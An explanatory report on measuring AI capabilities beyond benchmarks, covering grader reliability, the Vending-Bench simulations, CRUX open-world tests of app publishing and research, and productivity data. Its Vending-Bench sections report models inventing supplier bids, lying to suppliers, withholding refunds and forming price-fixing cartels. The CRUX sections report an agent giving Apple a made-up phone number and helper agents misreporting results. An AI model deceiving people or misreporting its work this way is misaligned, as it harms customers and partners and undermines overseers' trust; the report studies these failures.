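High agreement doesn't always mean reliable grading, either. Evaluators in the *Remote Labor Index* agreed 94.4% of the time, well above 71%, but nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree 95% of the time, because both would fail most projects. The agreement rate therefore can't show whether the evaluators could reliably recognise the few good projects. It would help to know how often a second evaluator confirmed a pass.

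Some disagreement between graders reflects taste rather than error. One client may want a bold logo and another a plain one. In such cases, more graders can show how popular a design is, but they can't find its correct score, because there isn't one.

### Using judges who already exist

Epoch AI proposes using existing judges well beyond mathematics contests. It asks whether an AI system could win a best paper award at a machine-learning conference, publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. Such tests would be messier than today's benchmarks, but Epoch thinks they would often be more informative.

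Epoch says the official marking of AI solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad went smoothly. The contest has six problems, worth up to seven points each, and its markers follow a detailed scheme for every problem. They gave Google's Gemini Deep Think 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI claimed the same score for its model, but three former medallists it had recruited marked the solutions, so Epoch's description fits Google's result better. OpenAI's score may be equally sound, but it offers less assurance because the company chose the markers.

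The olympiad is also an unusually easy case. A proof is mostly right or wrong, and the organisers have had decades to refine the marking. Conference reviewing is much less consistent. For *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues sent each of 882 papers to two separate committees at a leading machine-learning conference. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and each rejected about half of those the other accepted. If both had accepted 23% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so the decisions were more consistent than chance, but not by much.

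One accepted paper is therefore weak evidence of ability. Suppose a committee accepts a weak paper 10% of the time and a strong one 50% of the time. A developer who submits 20 weak papers can expect two acceptances, and an announcement that mentions only those two would look impressive. As with private testing on the Arena, outsiders need to know how many attempts there were. The simplest safeguard is for developers to register every submission with the organisers in advance.

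Judges who know that a model wrote a paper may be harder on it or more easily impressed, but hiding this breaks the rules of many journals and contests. An organiser could tell all the judges that some entries are by AI without saying which, as long as the judges agree to take part.

Most of these judges are volunteers with limited time. Checking 20 AI papers with three reviewers each uses 60 reviews that could have gone to human authors. A benchmark that relies on a profession's volunteer judges may therefore have to pay them or limit the number of entries, which brings back much of the cost the idea was meant to avoid.

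## Testing open-ended goals in real settings

A report for a client has no answer key, but whoever grades it can tell when the work is finished. Goals such as "run this business" or "find something new" don't come with a stated finish, a fixed starting point or repeatable runs, all of which a benchmark needs.

No two shops start with the same location and customers, and the job of running one has no natural end. If a tester hands a real shop to a second model, that model faces a different test, because it inherits the stock, debts and annoyed customers the first one left. In research, the starting point is whatever people already know, which changes every week. Nobody can describe a discovery precisely before someone makes it, and once one model has published it, the next can look it up.

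### How a checkable target changes the goal

Suppose an owner wants someone to run a vending machine well. To make this testable, a tester changes the goal to "have as much money in the bank as possible after one year". If the machine is half empty in the last week, the owner would refill it, because customers will still want drinks the week after. But an agent that buys $300 of drinks and earns only $200 from them by the final day lowers its score by $100, so it scores higher by letting the machine run down. Refunding $3 to an unhappy customer on day 364 also lowers the score, even if that customer would have spent $50 the following year.

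The tester could instead count unsold stock at the price the agent paid for it. Refilling the machine then doesn't lower the agent's score, but neither does filling a storeroom with drinks that nobody wants. Both rules are easy to check, but each rewards something the owner didn't ask for.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates this job and uses the rule that counts unsold stock. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It finds suppliers, orders by email and sets prices, while a second agent acts as the person who fills the machine. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the choice of products. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the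 agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task, for five hours, ended with $844. But Sonnet's worst result was $476, and four of the nine models averaged less than the $500 they started with. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to fill the vending machine and tried to close the business. When the $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point at which a model's working memory filled up.

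Those models date from early 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor lasts a full simulated year and adds complications such as hostile suppliers. It scores agents by their final bank balance, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July 2026. The record probably comes from the solo test, because TechFeed gives separate results for that test and for a competition between agents, though TechRepublic attributes the record to the competition. In the competition, Opus 5 ended with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

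The balance doesn't show how an agent earned the money. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Each unpaid refund leaves the balance higher by the amount the customer lost. Andon Labs, the startup that runs the test, tells agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, which partly explains this behaviour. Still, most owners who gave a manager that instruction would expect the manager to pay customers their refunds.

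A model's score can also fall when its behavior improves. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 dropped most of its predecessors' deceptive tactics, apart from some price-fixing, and did worse on the test. Honesty may not be the only reason for the lower score, since Opus 4.8 at its highest setting also produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so the harness had to compress its history more than twice as often. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return of the old tactics. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote, and in the company's other simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs.

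*AutoVend* (2026) makes the related point that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It reviews similar simulations, from a single supermarket to four online stores with a shared warehouse, and describes attempts to measure progress during a run or to trace gains and losses to particular actions. These methods help researchers diagnose a bad run, but people still have to decide whether an agent that lies to make a profit has managed the business well.

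A simulation also contains only the difficulties its designers thought of. In the original Vending-Bench formula, for example, the way an agent treats customers today does not affect tomorrow's sales. Andon Labs has therefore also tested agents on real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in company offices, with agents choosing the stock, prices and suppliers. Real customers can be harder to deal with than simulated ones, and Futurism contrasts the simulated profits with a newsroom vending business where the AI in charge lost the business's money.

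### Open-world evaluation

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) discusses a small office shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claude to manage. The shop eventually made a weekly profit, but people also talked Claude into giving away stock. The paper treats the shop as an open-world evaluation, a test in a real setting where nobody can fully specify success in advance or grade it automatically.

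Such a test usually consists of one or a few tasks, each of which might take a person days or weeks. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers then read the logs closely instead of relying on a single score. The category is loosely defined, and Kapoor and colleagues also include a few long projects that ran in closed test environments.

CRUX is a collaboration of researchers from universities, companies, non-profits and the UK's AI Security Institute, set up to run these tests regularly. It mainly aims to find the most that agents can do under favourable conditions, because something that takes a lot of money and help today may soon be cheap and common, and institutions need time to prepare. Benchmark averages are a poor source of that early warning.

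Under the CRUX protocol, the team first states which ability it is testing and what a success would show. It does dry runs to find faults in the setup, watches the real run live, and records every human intervention and the reason for it. Afterwards it publishes the logs and the cost.

Stating up front which ability was being tested would have prevented some confusion over an earlier project. An Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 on agents that wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. The compiler passed 99% of a demanding test suite and could compile the Linux kernel, but its output was less efficient than what GCC, a standard compiler, produces with its optimisations switched off. Enthusiasts and critics were judging different abilities. Enthusiasts were impressed that agents could build a compiler at all, while critics compared it with what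 a competent compiler engineer would produce.

In the first CRUX case, an agent had to make a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The team was less interested in the programming than in how the agent handled the certificates, forms, privacy policy and review. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the open-source harness OpenClaw, built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 was for building and submitting the app and the rest was for repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

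People stepped in five times. Four interventions were unavoidable, for instance because OpenClaw crashed or because Apple doesn't let software approve certain security prompts. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of where to find its login details. The logs also show that the agent gave Apple a made-up phone number instead of asking for one. Apple still approved the app, which also had a sound switch that did nothing.

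### Research questions with unpublished answers

A later CRUX study tested the other kind of goal, which is to find something new. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS but weren't yet public, so it couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

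The "Personas" question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal numbers. The "TabPFN" question was how to raise an alarm when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, with $3,000 of model use, web access and credits for running experiments. It had five days, which the team extended to six.

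The agents searched the literature, repaired crashing rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete, formatted papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw, which the researchers fixed. But the original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
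| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked as an alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

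Both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors' first attempts. The agents then tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents could also ask for AI reviews of their drafts, including from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Their papers were also over the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

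The team repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to check whether OpenClaw was to blame. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found more realistic data than the first agent had, but still ran experiments that were too small and made no novel contribution.

### What two papers can show

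The engineering result is the firmer of the two. A few clear successes are enough to show that agents can do something, and both agents here completed a long and varied series of technical steps.

Two failures can't show that agents are unable to do original research. With no successes in two attempts, the Wilson interval for the success rate still reaches 66%. Good conferences also reject most papers by people. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the committees accepted about 23% of papers, so two ordinary submissions would both have been rejected about 59% of the time. The low scores and the reasons for them are much stronger evidence, because a paper whose main conclusion doesn't follow from its experiments is a clear rejection.

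The study also had no human comparison. A good researcher with six days and the same budget might have failed too, so the study doesn't show that agents do worse than people in equal time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped much, because the agents left resources unused and the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. But the agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results.

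The graders weren't independent. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The paper discloses all this, and the team asked 12 collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The collaborators gave a median estimate of a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", and nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents handled errors better than expected, so the study didn't simply confirm its authors' views.

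The study also used models that others have since overtaken. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with Opus 5 and Fable 5, among others. They couldn't originally test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### Cost, human help and the missing trend

The case for open-world evaluation rests largely on problems found in the logs. An automatic grader that checked only whether the app was in Apple's store would have passed the agent and missed the invented phone number. In the research runs, helper agents made up or misreported results five times. The main agent caught each error before the final draft, so a grader given only the final papers would have missed them.

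Kapoor and colleagues themselves list the main objections to such tests, including cost. Telling apart two systems with success rates of 30% and 60% takes about 39 runs of each, as calculated earlier. With a budget of $3,000 per run, that could cost $117,000 per system, excluding the experiments and the reviewers' time. If each run used a different question, the organisers would also have to find 39 unpublished papers with willing authors.

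Nobody can repeat these runs exactly, because Apple's reviewers and the web both change. Publishing the logs partly helps, because anyone can use them to confirm that the agent made up a phone number. But readers can't tell from one log how often the agent would do so in 100 runs.

The result may also depend on how much people helped. Recording every intervention lets readers apply their own standard. The app run failed if any help counts as failure, but it needed help only once if just the agent's own mistakes count. Classifying the interventions still takes some judgement, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to blame the crash on the infrastructure. In the research study, the help can't easily explain the rejections, since the team gave the agents an extra day and asked them to make their papers more readable.

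Single successes can mislead too. If ten teams each give one attempt to an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one team will have a success to report. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget or number of attempts where possible.

The lack of a trend line is harder to fix. Kapoor and colleagues accept that these tests can't rank models cleanly, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. If a new model does better on next year's research question, the question may just have been easier. Researchers could also run an old model on each new question, much as testing one model on two benchmarks helps put them on the same scale. That would roughly double the cost, and it would work only while the old model is still available.

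For now, open-world tests are more useful for discovering what to measure than for tracking how fast it changes. For example, after finding an invented phone number in one log, a benchmark designer can write 100 tasks that check for invented contact details.

### Records of real use

Researchers can also study what happens when people use AI in their normal work. One measure, discussed earlier, is the success rate companies report for their own agents. Others are the amount of code people write, the number of products they release and the time they save. These measures can lead to very different conclusions about the same tool.

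Suppose a programmer needs four hours to write a change to a program, and a colleague needs four hours to review it. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, each change takes five hours of work instead of eight, a saving of 38%. But the colleague can still review only two changes in an eight-hour day, so the number of finished changes doesn't rise. If the two of them shared both jobs, they could finish 3.2 changes a day, a rise of 60%.

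*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare people who took up AI tools with similar developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total rise to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

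Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one does little to replace the other. In a simplified version with two equally important inputs,

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is coding with AI and H is human work, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Doubling A from there adds less than two percentage points, and even unlimited coding would bring the total rise to just 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows why releases are a poor measure of progress in the models, since a much better coding model could barely change the number of releases.

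Counting releases doesn't show whether anyone wanted the software. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. This may be partly because people have limited time for apps, so a good new one often takes users from an old one.

Counts of written code can also rise because checking becomes less thorough. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company through what the paper's subtitle calls a "2x mandate". The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests with no human review therefore grew about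 ninefold, from 11 in every 100 to about 99 in the 310 that replaced them.

AI-written pull requests were as likely to be accepted as the others. They were also larger, so developers don't seem to have raised the count just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company's reviewing changed partway through, which makes the acceptance rate less reassuring and the number of accepted pull requests harder to compare over time as a measure of progress.

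Time saved is the most direct of these measures, but measuring it requires someone to do comparable work without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 246 tasks, done by 16 developers, to either allow or forbid AI. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They took about 20% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Their misjudgment is another reason to distrust the productivity polls of Anthropic's staff discussed earlier.

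The result applies to experienced people, familiar code and the tools of early 2025. METR, which ran the trial, started another in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but considers the new data unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers refused to take part this time because they didn't want to work without AI, and they are probably the people who gain most from it. For example, if AI saves 40 developers 40% of their time and saves another 40 nothing, the average saving is 20%. If 30 of the first group refuse to join, the average among the remaining 50 is 8%.

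Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.
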